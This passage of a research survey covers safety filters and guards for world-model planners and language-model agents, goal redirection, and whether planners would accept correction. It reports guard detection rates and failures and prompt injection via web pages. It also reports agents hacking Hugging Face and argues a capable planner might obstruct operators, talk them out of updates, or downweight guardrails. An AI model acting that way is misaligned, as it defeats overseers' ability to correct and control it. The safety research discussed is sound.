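In one recording of the task with the red and green blocks, the filter flagged a fall as unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier alone reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The next table compares the DreamerV3 policy with and without filters. SQRL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of a violation and overrides the policy when that estimate exceeds a chosen threshold.

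| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented almost half of the violations without stopping the work, but one trial in five still failed. Each method had only 50 trials, so the difference between 20 and 22 per cent is one trial.

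Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka robot arm that handled an open bag of Skittles. They used DINO-WM as the world model and trained it on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled. When a person operating the arm by remote control tried to jerk the bag up by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. It let the person lift the bag by its open end, and slowed side-to-side movements without blocking them.

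The researchers deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. On an open bag, this policy often spilled about 85 per cent of the sweets. In 15 trials with the filter, the number of runs with any spill fell by 63.6 per cent, and all but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5 per cent of the sweets. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 trials with or without it.

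Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution, which reinforcement learning does not find, would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot would do its best to avoid failures as its model represents them.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines a world model trained without examples of a hazard. A simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training recordings never show it inside one of them. When the world model rolls out a path into that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving into the region as safe.

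Checking whether the predicted state looks unusual would not catch this, because the jump ends in an ordinary scene. Tian and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to detect adversarial plans. Seo and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the transition instead. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and the action, each with an estimate of its own spread. The uncertainty u is:

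u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, as they might for a dice roll, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, their average is much wider than any one of them, and u is large. The measure is meant to detect what the networks have not learned and ignore randomness that more data would not remove.

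The filter then counts high uncertainty as a failure by using a new margin:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ sets the scale. If ε is 2, u is 3 and κ is 1, the margin is −1, even if the classifier rates the predicted scene as safe. The rest of the computation stays the same, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

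Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings. In the simplest form of the method, an engineer who has 99 uncertainty scores and wants to accept at least 95 per cent of familiar cases sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. A new case from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent probability of scoring at or below that threshold. Because consecutive steps depend on each other, Seo and colleagues calculate one score for each whole recording. They assume that the recordings are drawn independently from the same source as the training data.

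This guarantee limits false alarms but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar case, because no one has a representative sample of situations that the robot has never met. If the networks agree on a false prediction, the filter allows the action. Seo and colleagues report that the filter steered a real Franka arm away from failures in tasks that included a game of Jenga, where the recordings show only a few of the ways the tower can fall.

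Both filters enforce a definition of failure that their designers chose before training. *AnySafe* (2025), also from Bajcsy's group, describes a filter that takes an image of the forbidden situation as an extra input. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so a user can supply a new one at run time. Conformal prediction sets the limit on how similar a state may become to that image. The image has to show what the user wants to prevent, and the encoder has to keep that feature.

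An engineer also has to decide what happens after the filter rejects an action. If a fallback policy takes over, the planner never searches for actions that satisfy the filter. If the planner instead proposes new actions until one passes, it can find unsafe actions that the filter accepts, just as it finds plans whose cost the world model underestimates.

### Guards for agents built on language models

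An agent that uses a language model to operate a computer can also take a harmless-looking step that makes a later failure unavoidable. Many existing guards block the agent's next output if they classify it as unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking can itself cause harm. For example, if a car is speeding toward an obstacle, blocking its steering command without substituting a different one would lead to a crash. They apply the theory of safety filters to text.

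ReGuard is a guard built from a small language model. It trains in a simulator, where it can observe the actual results, and learns a safety value for each possible output. Because this value already summarises what is likely to follow, ReGuard does not roll out a world model at run time. In the main test, it reads a written description of a road and steers a simulated car between obstacles. The table gives results for guards that controlled the car at every step.

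| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted, trained on the ideal guard's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The short-sighted guards learned from labels on individual outputs instead of from what happened later. One of them failed less often than ReGuard because its labels came from a guard that had already computed the consequences. The comparison therefore supports training on consequences, but a guard does not have to compute them itself if its teacher has done so.

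A good fallback also has to take over in time. Pandya and colleagues combined the stronger short-sighted guard with a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash. Safe success hardly improved, because the monitor often gave its warning after a crash had become unavoidable. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback together, but the monitor still detected only 56 per cent of the cases in which the fallback would fail. It therefore often let the agent continue when the fallback could no longer rescue it.

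ReGuard needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, and it enforces one fixed definition of failure. Designers who lack such a simulator can ask a large language model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. In its example of a delayed risk, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running, which breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

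Before each action, SafePred's language model predicts the action's immediate result and likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists any safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. SafePred does not predict intermediate states one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such rollouts unreliable on a changing computer screen.

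With GPT-4o as the agent, compliance with the rules, as judged by a language model, rose from 87.0 to 99.0 per cent on the benchmark OS-Harm and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on WASP. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 22.0 to 35.0 per cent on OS-Harm and from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent on WASP. The large gain in compliance on WASP came from resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages, which Chen and colleagues class as a short-term risk. On the tasks with long-term risks, the unguarded agent already complied in 93.2 per cent of cases, which left little room for looking further ahead to improve compliance.

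*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for SafePred. On four other benchmarks, SafePred flagged only 14.7 to 37.5 per cent of unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. The two papers measured different things, because Chen and colleagues let the agent respond to the guard's advice, while Lin and colleagues recorded whether the guard raised an alarm. But a guard that depends on its advice being right should also detect most dangers.

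DreamGuard, Lin and colleagues' own system, uses a small latent world model in the style of Dreamer. It keeps a summary of the agent's actions so far and predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. One output estimates whether the action itself is dangerous, and a second estimates whether the run is heading towards danger. The second output learns from labels that rise as a known hazard approaches. At run time, DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps, so several weak signs can together trigger an alarm. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

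On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe ones. In most of the unsafe runs, it intervened several steps before the first dangerous action. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction on safe SafetyDrift runs. With the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 29.4 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks. The guarantee that conformal prediction provides does not carry over to a new source of data.

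When DreamGuard protected a working agent built on GPT-5.1, its safety rate was 72.9 per cent, and the agent kept a utility rate of 90.4 per cent on harmless tasks. DreamGuard monitors the agent and can interrupt it, but unlike a full safety filter, it does not offer a safer action.

### Do the predictions make the agents safer?

A guard can improve safety for reasons that have little to do with its predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could ask a language model for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on such a prediction. The tests covered office work on a computer (HarnessAudit) and simulated household tasks (IS-Bench). In the table, the HarnessAudit figures are scores out of 100 for staying within the agent's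 permissions, and the IS-Bench figures are percentages of tasks that the agent verifiably completed without breaking a safety rule.

| Agent | HarnessAudit: none | Optional | Enforced | IS-Bench: none | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
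| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Enforced checks improved the HarnessAudit score of all four agents, although the paper's title could suggest that they never help. Optional predictions had mixed effects, and in the household tasks even enforced checks helped only one agent. The checks also multiplied the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 6.3 on HarnessAudit and by 3.2 on IS-Bench.

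The predictions were a weak point. Most recorded actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models detected far fewer risks when they had to predict more than one action ahead, although their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Zhao and colleagues altered the content of the predictions to test whether it mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points compared with normal enforced checks, but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1, higher than with the real predictions, but a task-completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a test of a predictive guard needs a comparison with a guard that interrupts just as often but without regard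 to risk.

Part of the problem is specific to language-model agents, which can ignore a warning or stop checking after a favourable forecast. A planner like DINO-WM cannot ignore the predicted state, because it calculates cost directly from that state. Unreliable long-range prediction is a problem for both.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to prove the safety properties that the filters above approximate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability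 of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible.

In Nakamura and colleagues' filter, the counterparts to these parts are the learned world model, the failure classifier and the safety value, all neural networks fitted to data. Nobody has proved anything about their errors. In the car test, the researchers could count the states wrongly classed as safe only because they already knew which states were safe.

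The main objection, made by Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and nobody can describe the physical world in enough detail to get strong guarantees about it. For example, if a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but the world model is wrong in a relevant way in 1 in 100 deployments, the overall limit is slightly above 1 in 100, and a stricter proof would hardly lower it.

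Defenders can reply that a model need not be exact to support a proof. It can give a range of possible next states, and the guarantee holds as long as the real one falls within the range. The system can also watch for observations outside the range and switch to a simple fallback when one occurs. The margin e in the barrier condition works in the same way, and widening either the margin or the range leaves fewer useful actions that the verifier can approve. Engineers may be able to find a range that is both reliable and narrow for a power grid or a factory, but no one knows how to do so for an agent that talks to people or acts on the open internet.

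The specification is a separate difficulty, because a proof that a robot will not spill anything does not show that it will not burn someone. One reply is that a system with a narrow job needs only a list of the harms it could plausibly cause, not a full account of human values. The list can still be incomplete, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

The proposal does not always require verifying a large neural network, which critics also doubt is possible. A large, untrusted network could suggest a plan together with a proof, and a small, trusted program could check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. This would remove the need to trust the planner, but the world model and the specification would still have to be right.

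In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for such proofs and try them in specific industries. None of the filters and guards described here has such a proof. Their mathematical guarantees cover only an ideal solution inside the learned model, or the rate of false alarms on familiar data.

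## Changing the goal of a deployed planner

Limits rule out some plans, and the cost determines which of the remaining plans the agent carries out. To give a deployed robot a different job, an operator can, in principle, keep its world model, replace the cost and run the search again. The world model can stay because it predicts what a push does to a block, which does not depend on where anyone wants the block to go. The operator does not have to find the goal first, whereas researchers had to do so with networks that plan internally.

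In the earlier example of a block on a line, with s′ = s + 0.5a, the planner finds two pushes of strength 1 to move the block from 0 to 1. If the operator moves the goal to −1, the cost becomes (s₂ + 1)². Its derivative with respect to each push is s₂ + 1, which equals 1 at the start of the search, so the search lowers both pushes and approaches (−1, −1). The policy trained to copy the original planner, A(s) = 1 − s, still pushes the block toward 1 until an engineer retrains it.

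A policy that takes the goal as an input can match the planner's first push for any goal g by using the rule A(s, g) = g − s. But a network learns such a rule only if its training covers enough combinations of situation and goal, whereas a world model can learn from movements made for any goal. The world model's advantage should be greatest when the recordings contain many kinds of movement but few of the goals an operator might later want.

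Agents that learn from rewards are harder to redirect. Barbeau and colleagues point out that such methods work only for tasks where someone has supplied rewards. In Dreamer, for example, the reward predictor, the critic and the policy all depend on the old task. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* suggests that an agent given a new goal may need to change these parts but not relearn how the world behaves. The paper does not test this.

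### Goal images on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a test of V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, the public collection of robot recordings used for training. Researchers trained the world model on less than 62 hours of DROID video, in which people operated a Franka arm by remote control. They used no rewards and no labels for the task or its success. For each task in the test, they supplied one or more goal images. The planner searched for actions with CEM, and the robot executed only the first action before the planner searched again.

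They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to copy recorded actions that lead to a goal image. Octo also accepts new goal images, so an operator can redirect either system. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
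| Reach a position while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Reach a position while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

V-JEPA 2-AC used the same weights for every task. It succeeded more often at picking up and placing objects than at grasping alone. Placing an object requires a grasp, so the trials cannot all have been equally hard. The operators also helped with the longer pick-and-place tasks by supplying three images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner pursued each image for a fixed number of steps.

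Moving to a new laboratory also took some manual adjustment. The model has to infer from the camera image which way the robot's commands will move the arm, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate images in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, including DROID, and gave the planner a single image of the finished scene. They also tested π0-FAST and π0.5, two policies that take written instructions. None of the systems received extra task-specific training. The next table gives success rates in per cent on a real Franka arm.

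| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67 | 50 | 27 |

Zholus and colleagues suspect that the policies failed at lifting because DROID consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely contains the verb "lift". An image goal does not depend on vocabulary. Because the systems differed in training and in the form of their goals, the researchers treat the policies' results as context rather than as a direct comparison.

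A practical drawback of goal images is that someone may have to arrange the finished scene before asking the robot to produce it. To make one, Zholus and colleagues moved the robot through a set motion and placed the object in its gripper by hand.

An operator can also supply a clear goal image that the world model is too weak to use. In a simulated kitchen, RoboJEPA had to push an object and return the arm to its starting pose, so the goal image differed from the first image only in the object's position. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded, even though the test counted any movement of the object towards its target as a success.

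*Slot-JEPA* (2026) gives further evidence that the world model often causes the failure. Its tests cover 108 cases in which a robot arm must reach, pick, rotate or place, with up to two goal images for successive stages. A planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, succeeded in 35.2 per cent of cases. Replacing only its predictor, while scoring the goal in the same way, raised this to 58.3 per cent. Slot-JEPA, which organises its predictions around objects, reached 86.1 per cent.

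Some agents that are not planners can also take on new tasks without retraining. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a Franka arm directly. It succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten tasks for which the benchmark provides no training data, including stacking blocks in a given order. On the same tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 18. A planner's particular advantage is that the operator knows where the goal is stored and can replace it without changing anything else.

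### Goals stated in words

An operator often has no image of the finished job but can describe it in words. For SLIM, their pushing benchmark, Strohm and colleagues trained a network to turn instructions into goal latents. The network combines the encoder's representation of the current scene with a numerical summary of the instruction from a fixed language model. The planner then searches for actions that bring the predicted states close to the network's output. The encoder, the world model and the planner do not change.

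The network learned to predict the latent state of the next stage of a push. Its training data were 40,000 simulated scenes, each showing the stages of a push with a sentence for each stage. To check that the network used the sentence, Strohm and colleagues swapped the zone named in the instruction with one of a different colour. In all 300 trials, the pusher ended closer to the named zone. When the sentence named a colour absent from the scene, the success rate for moving the pusher to a zone fell to 10 per cent.

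The next table shows success rates in per cent for different ways of stating the same goals. In the medium task, the pusher, object and zone are in a line, while the hard task requires steering the object.

| Goal given as | Move the pusher to a zone | Push an object, medium | Push an object, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image of the finished scene | 98 | 27 | 16 |
| One image for each stage | 99 | 62 | 55 |
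| One sentence | 84 | 4 | 4 |
| One sentence for each stage | 82 | 25 | 25 |
| One sentence for each stage, with unfamiliar nouns | 74 | 9 | 6 |

In another run, the image planner scored 100 per cent at moving the pusher, compared with the same 84 per cent for single sentences. The hard pushing task is better evidence than the medium one, because a policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one well-chosen direction solves 20 per cent of the medium scenes and none of the hard ones.

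A single sentence rarely produced a successful push. Three sentences worked as well as an image of the finished scene. The first told the robot to move behind the object, the second told it to push the object halfway, and the third described the object in the zone. Part of the difficulty comes from planning rather than language, since the planner also did much better with an image for each stage than with only the final image. It can reach a nearby goal before its prediction errors grow too large.

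Naming the objects and zones with nouns that had never appeared in training removed most of this gain, cutting success at pushing from 25 per cent to 9 and 6 per cent. Success at moving the pusher fell much less, so an operator who tested the new wording only on that task could miss the problem. The obvious fix is to train the language network on more varied wording, which would not require a new world model.

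Barbeau and colleagues' planner, LAGO, divides the task into stages itself. Its predictor can predict the next latent state from an action, or take an instruction and a number between 0 and 1 and predict the latent state at that fraction of the task. In most experiments, LAGO predicts five subgoals, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and updates them before each action. The cost measures how close the rollout comes to each subgoal at its nearest point, with less weight on later subgoals. The plan can curve around an obstacle because it does not have to stay close to every subgoal throughout.

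When the route was complicated, LAGO outperformed a policy trained to copy the same demonstrations from the same instructions. In Kingdom, a grid world where entering water ends the attempt, LAGO reached goals ten steps away in 84 per cent of trials and the policy in 30 per cent. Both reached every goal in a simpler two-room task. The policy was better at moving a cube over the two longest distances, succeeding in 45 and 40 per cent of trials compared with LAGO's 29 and 11 per cent. Barbeau and colleagues think this is because the world model predicts grasps poorly.

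LAGO learned its subgoals from 10,000 expert demonstrations with written instructions, and learned the dynamics at the same time. An instruction for a new kind of job may therefore require new demonstrations, and further training could change the world model too. Strohm and colleagues avoid changing the world model by using a separate network. They also note that LAGO has not been tested with reworded instructions.

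### When a small distance does not mean progress

A goal image or sentence usually becomes a point in latent space, and the planner tries to minimize its distance to that point. This distance can be a poor guide. In a room divided by a wall, a ball just across the wall from its goal looks almost the same in an image as a ball at the goal. To reach the goal, the ball may first have to move away from it, towards a distant doorway. If the rollout ends before the ball gets through the doorway, those necessary first moves increase the distance, so the planner rejects them.

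*Learning Latent Goal Costs* tested the latent distance without a world model. It took images with the ball at different positions and compared each image's latent distance to the goal image with the length of the shortest legal route. For positions across the wall from the goal, the latent distance ranked pairs correctly in 48.5 per cent of cases, no better than guessing. Even a perfect world model would not help a planner whose cost ranks outcomes this badly.

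The distance also counts features irrelevant to the goal. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, trace part of this problem to the training term that prevents collapse in LeWorldModel. This term pushes all 192 latent numbers to vary, even in a task where only a ball's two coordinates change. Some directions in latent space therefore contain mostly noise, but the usual distance gives them the same weight as the rest.

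Jang and Ryoo find the noisy directions by fitting a simple rule to the recorded latent states:

z′ = Az + noise, where the noise has covariance I − AAᵀ

A is a matrix that predicts the next latent state z′ from the current one, z, without using the action, and I is the identity matrix. The second part follows from the assumption that the latent states keep the same standard normal distribution over time, so the noise must replace exactly the variance that A removes. The variance of the noise is 1 − λ² in a direction that A multiplies by λ, so it is 0.19 for λ = 0.9 and 0.96 for λ = 0.2. The planner then measures the distance only in the most predictable directions.

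Suppose the first latent number tracks the ball's position and the second is mostly noise. Plan A ends 0.2 from the goal in the first number and 1.0 in the second, while plan B ends 0.8 from it in the first and 0.1 in the second. The ordinary squared distances are 1.04 for plan A and 0.65 for plan B, so the planner chooses plan B. If the distance includes only the first number, the values are 0.04 and 0.64, and the planner chooses plan A, which leaves the ball closer to the goal.

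In tests with a longer planning horizon, this change raised the success rate from 60 to 96.7 per cent in a two-room task and from 42 to 96.7 per cent in a U-shaped maze. In a larger maze, it added 15.3 percentage points. The encoder, predictor and search were unchanged. Keeping random directions brought no comparable gain, which suggests that the choice of directions mattered. The method helped little or not at all on the two-jointed arm, cube and Push-T tasks.

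The method depends on how the encoder was trained. When the encoder was trained without a term to spread out the latent states, success in the two-room task stayed at 52 per cent. The method also chooses directions by how predictable they were in the recordings, regardless of the new goal. If the new goal concerns something that changed unpredictably in them, such as whether a person is in the room, the projection could remove information the planner needs.

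### Learning a better cost from attempts

*Learning Latent Goal Costs* instead trains a small network, called an adapter, to transform latent states before the planner compares them with the goal. The world model still receives the original states. Because the ordinary distance works well near a goal, the method first runs the planner from nearby starting points. It then trains the adapter on these attempts, plans with it from slightly farther away, and repeats the process until the starting points cover the space.

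Most of the training signal comes from the order of events in successful attempts. A state that the agent reached later should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one. If c(early) and c(late) are the costs of two such states, the loss is:

max{0, m + c(late) − c(early)}

Here m is the margin by which the later state's cost should be lower than the earlier state's. If m is 0.1 and the costs are 0.5 for the earlier state and 0.7 for the later one, the loss is 0.3, so training changes the adapter to reverse their order. A later state may not be better if the agent took a detour, so the researchers cut loops out of the recorded routes. They also used failed attempts, ranking states by their similarity to those on successful routes.

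The adapter raised success from 54 to 98 per cent in DotWall, which has two rooms, and from 82 to 96 per cent in a maze, with 50 trials in each. In DotWall, most of the gain came from goals in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. None of the test goals had appeared in the adapter's training. An operator could therefore change the goal within a familiar building without fitting a new cost function each time.

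The evidence for unfamiliar buildings is less direct. After the researchers moved the wall and the doorway, the adapted cost ranked 85.8 per cent of pairs of positions correctly, compared with 71.9 per cent for the ordinary distance, but they did not report planning success in the new layouts. The training data for DotWall came from 6,121 attempts, with a success signal and starting points spread around each goal. A robot with many joints would need far more starting points to cover its possible positions, and each attempt would take time and might cause damage.

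### New weights on existing terms

LeCun's configurator could redirect an agent by reweighting the cost terms it already has, without a new image, sentence or learned cost. For example, a delivery robot could give more weight to saving battery at night and to speed during the day.

New weights can only change the balance between things the terms already measure. No weighting of speed and energy terms will make a robot sort parcels by colour. Raising the weight on a task can also override a safety penalty, as it did with the overheating motor.

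DINO-WM and LeWorldModel do not test reweighting because their basic cost has only one term. The nearest evidence comes from Pham and Bera's planner, where reweighting had erratic effects, but both terms in that planner measure distance to the same goal. An operator should therefore test new weights on the actual task rather than assuming that a larger weight will produce proportionally more of what the term measures.

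### What does not follow the new goal

Replacing the cost redirects the search, but other trained parts can still steer the robot towards the old goal. This is easiest to recognise when an amortised policy chooses the actions, because the robot carries on doing its old job competently. If the policy only supplies the starting guess for a search, the effect may be weaker, and the planner may settle on a poor plan close to the old one. An engineer can detect both problems by comparing the policy's actions with those of a planner that starts from scratch under the new cost, and can fix them by switching the policy off and retraining it on the new planner's actions. The robot will be slower until the policy is retrained; V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needed 16 seconds to plan each action.

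An old critic can produce behaviour that matches neither goal. Suppose the block is at 0 and its goal has moved from 1 to −1. The planner looks one step ahead and adds the new cost to a critic trained for the old goal:

(s + 1)² + (s − 1)² = 2s² + 2

The total is lowest at 0, so the planner leaves the block where it is. If the critic has three times the weight, the total is lowest at 0.5, and the block moves towards the old goal. An engineer can test for the critic's influence by setting its weight to zero and checking whether the plan changes direction.

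A critic can become outdated even if the cost it predicts has not changed. For example, the robot that always drove back to its charger in time would have a critic that is wrong for a job without those trips. The engineer can apply a new cost to states already in memory, but those states came from the old behaviour, so the critic also needs experience of the new job, either from real attempts or from rollouts that the world model can predict accurately.

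Changing the goal can also fail because the encoder discards information the new goal requires. Suppose an operator asks the planner to switch off a lamp, but the encoder doesn't represent the lamp. Images with the lamp on and off will then have nearly the same latent state, so the planner may treat the goal as reached before it does anything. The operator can test for this by encoding two images that differ only in whether the lamp is on, or by training a probe to predict this from the latent state. Changing the cost function cannot restore the missing information. The engineer has to retrain the encoder, and then the world model too, because it predicts in the encoder's latent space.

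Strohm and colleagues found a quick check for the worst cases. They gave the world model 32 random actions from the same starting state and calculated the ratio of the variance of its predictions to how far the predictions moved from that state. Every configuration with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. On SLIM, the original LeWorldModel's ratio was 0.0004, and the planner's costs for 1,000 random action sequences varied by only about 0.1 per cent of their average, which left almost no basis for choosing between them. A higher ratio does not guarantee good planning, since success rates above the threshold ranged from 1 to 83 per cent. The check also does not involve a particular goal, so it could miss an encoder that tracks the robot's arm but ignores the lamp.

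The new goal may also take the agent into situations that the recordings never covered, where the planner predicts success but the robot misses. After each action, an engineer can compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of the new camera image. A sudden increase in the difference suggests that the model's predictions have become unreliable. Some failures require new recordings, but better training on the existing ones can also help. Zholus and colleagues found that small models often left the arm stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Training the larger models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, with sharper images, made them much more reliable at getting around it.

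All these repairs assume that errors in the world model are accidental. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered world model can misdirect a planner whose goal and code are unchanged.

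## Whether such a planner would accept correction

Planners such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC cannot resist a change of goal because their world models do not include the person who makes the change. A more capable world model might include people, power supplies and the planner's own software. The planner could then predict a change of goal and compare plans that allow it with plans that prevent it.

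Yann LeCun expects people to keep control of such agents by designing their costs well. But Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that an agent built as LeCun describes would probably try to escape human control. They disagree mainly about the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the cost module.

### LeCun's case for control by design

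LeCun wants designers to determine an agent's behaviour through its objectives, and some of the terms he suggests for its intrinsic cost are social. A robot's cost could fall when people praise it or when it perceives joy in those nearby, and rise when it perceives their pain. Safety guardrails would be added to the same cost as further terms. He says the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)".

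Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, says it wants to build systems that "are controllable and safe", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. The quoted statement does not include a method for achieving this.

In October 2026, LeCun commented on a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their limits. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview published by Fortune on 1 October, he called the incidents "totally preventable". He said "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them.

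He repeated the diagnosis in Seoul on 12 October. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said that fine-tuning alone cannot fully constrain a language model, but that future systems that plan towards objectives could check safety constraints before they act (*图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). He admitted that this would not be simple to build, but thinks engineers can solve it. According to a Korean report of the same event (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule humanity.

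If the agents did exactly what people had asked, better sandboxes would contain them but would not change what they were trying to do. A planner also does what its cost function specifies, so under LeCun's explanation, the choice of cost function matters more. A check before each action could stop a plan to obstruct an operator, but only if someone has written a constraint against obstruction and the world model predicts that the plan would violate it. It is much harder to write a constraint against talking the operator out of an update than one against jamming the update port.

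LeCun told the Seoul meeting that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026), and he offers world models as the remedy. A world model that could predict how an action affects people could also predict what those people might do to the agent. Engineers who test a jet can assume that it will not act differently to avoid being grounded, but they may not be able to assume this about a planner that models its inspectors.

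### A cost closed to tampering and to repair

An agent that could retrain its intrinsic cost might learn to give every state a cost of zero, and it would then have no reason to do anything useful. LeCun is therefore right to exclude the intrinsic cost from training. But he also bans external modifications, with no exception for the owner. The ban would stop an attacker from corrupting the cost, but it would also stop the designers from correcting their own mistake.

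Suppose a care-home robot has an intrinsic term for the joy of people nearby, which its designers measured by counting smiles. The staff find that the robot keeps telling jokes to a resident who wants to sleep. The configurator can stop the jokes by lowering the term's weight, but this also removes the robot's reason to cheer up anyone else. Someone has to rewrite the term to measure whether the resident wants company, because changing its weight doesn't change what it measures.

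The configurator is also an uncertain means of control, because LeCun leaves open how it would be trained and his architecture diagram shows no separate channel for an operator to set the weights. Suppose training favours configurators that lower the agent's total cost. A guardrail term with a value of 4 and a weight of 1 adds 4 to the total. If the configurator cuts the weight to 0.1, the term adds only 0.4, although the danger is the same. Designers could set a minimum weight for guardrail terms or let only the operator change those weights.

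A less strict reading of "immutable" would leave room for repairs. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Roman Leventov suggested treating the intrinsic cost as learning very slowly, with people revising it cautiously between versions of the system. He thought the higher levels of the world model would have to change just as slowly, so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of it could keep up. He guessed those levels should hardly change over any five-year period. Such slow change would suit a factory robot better than an agent that has to learn about new surroundings.

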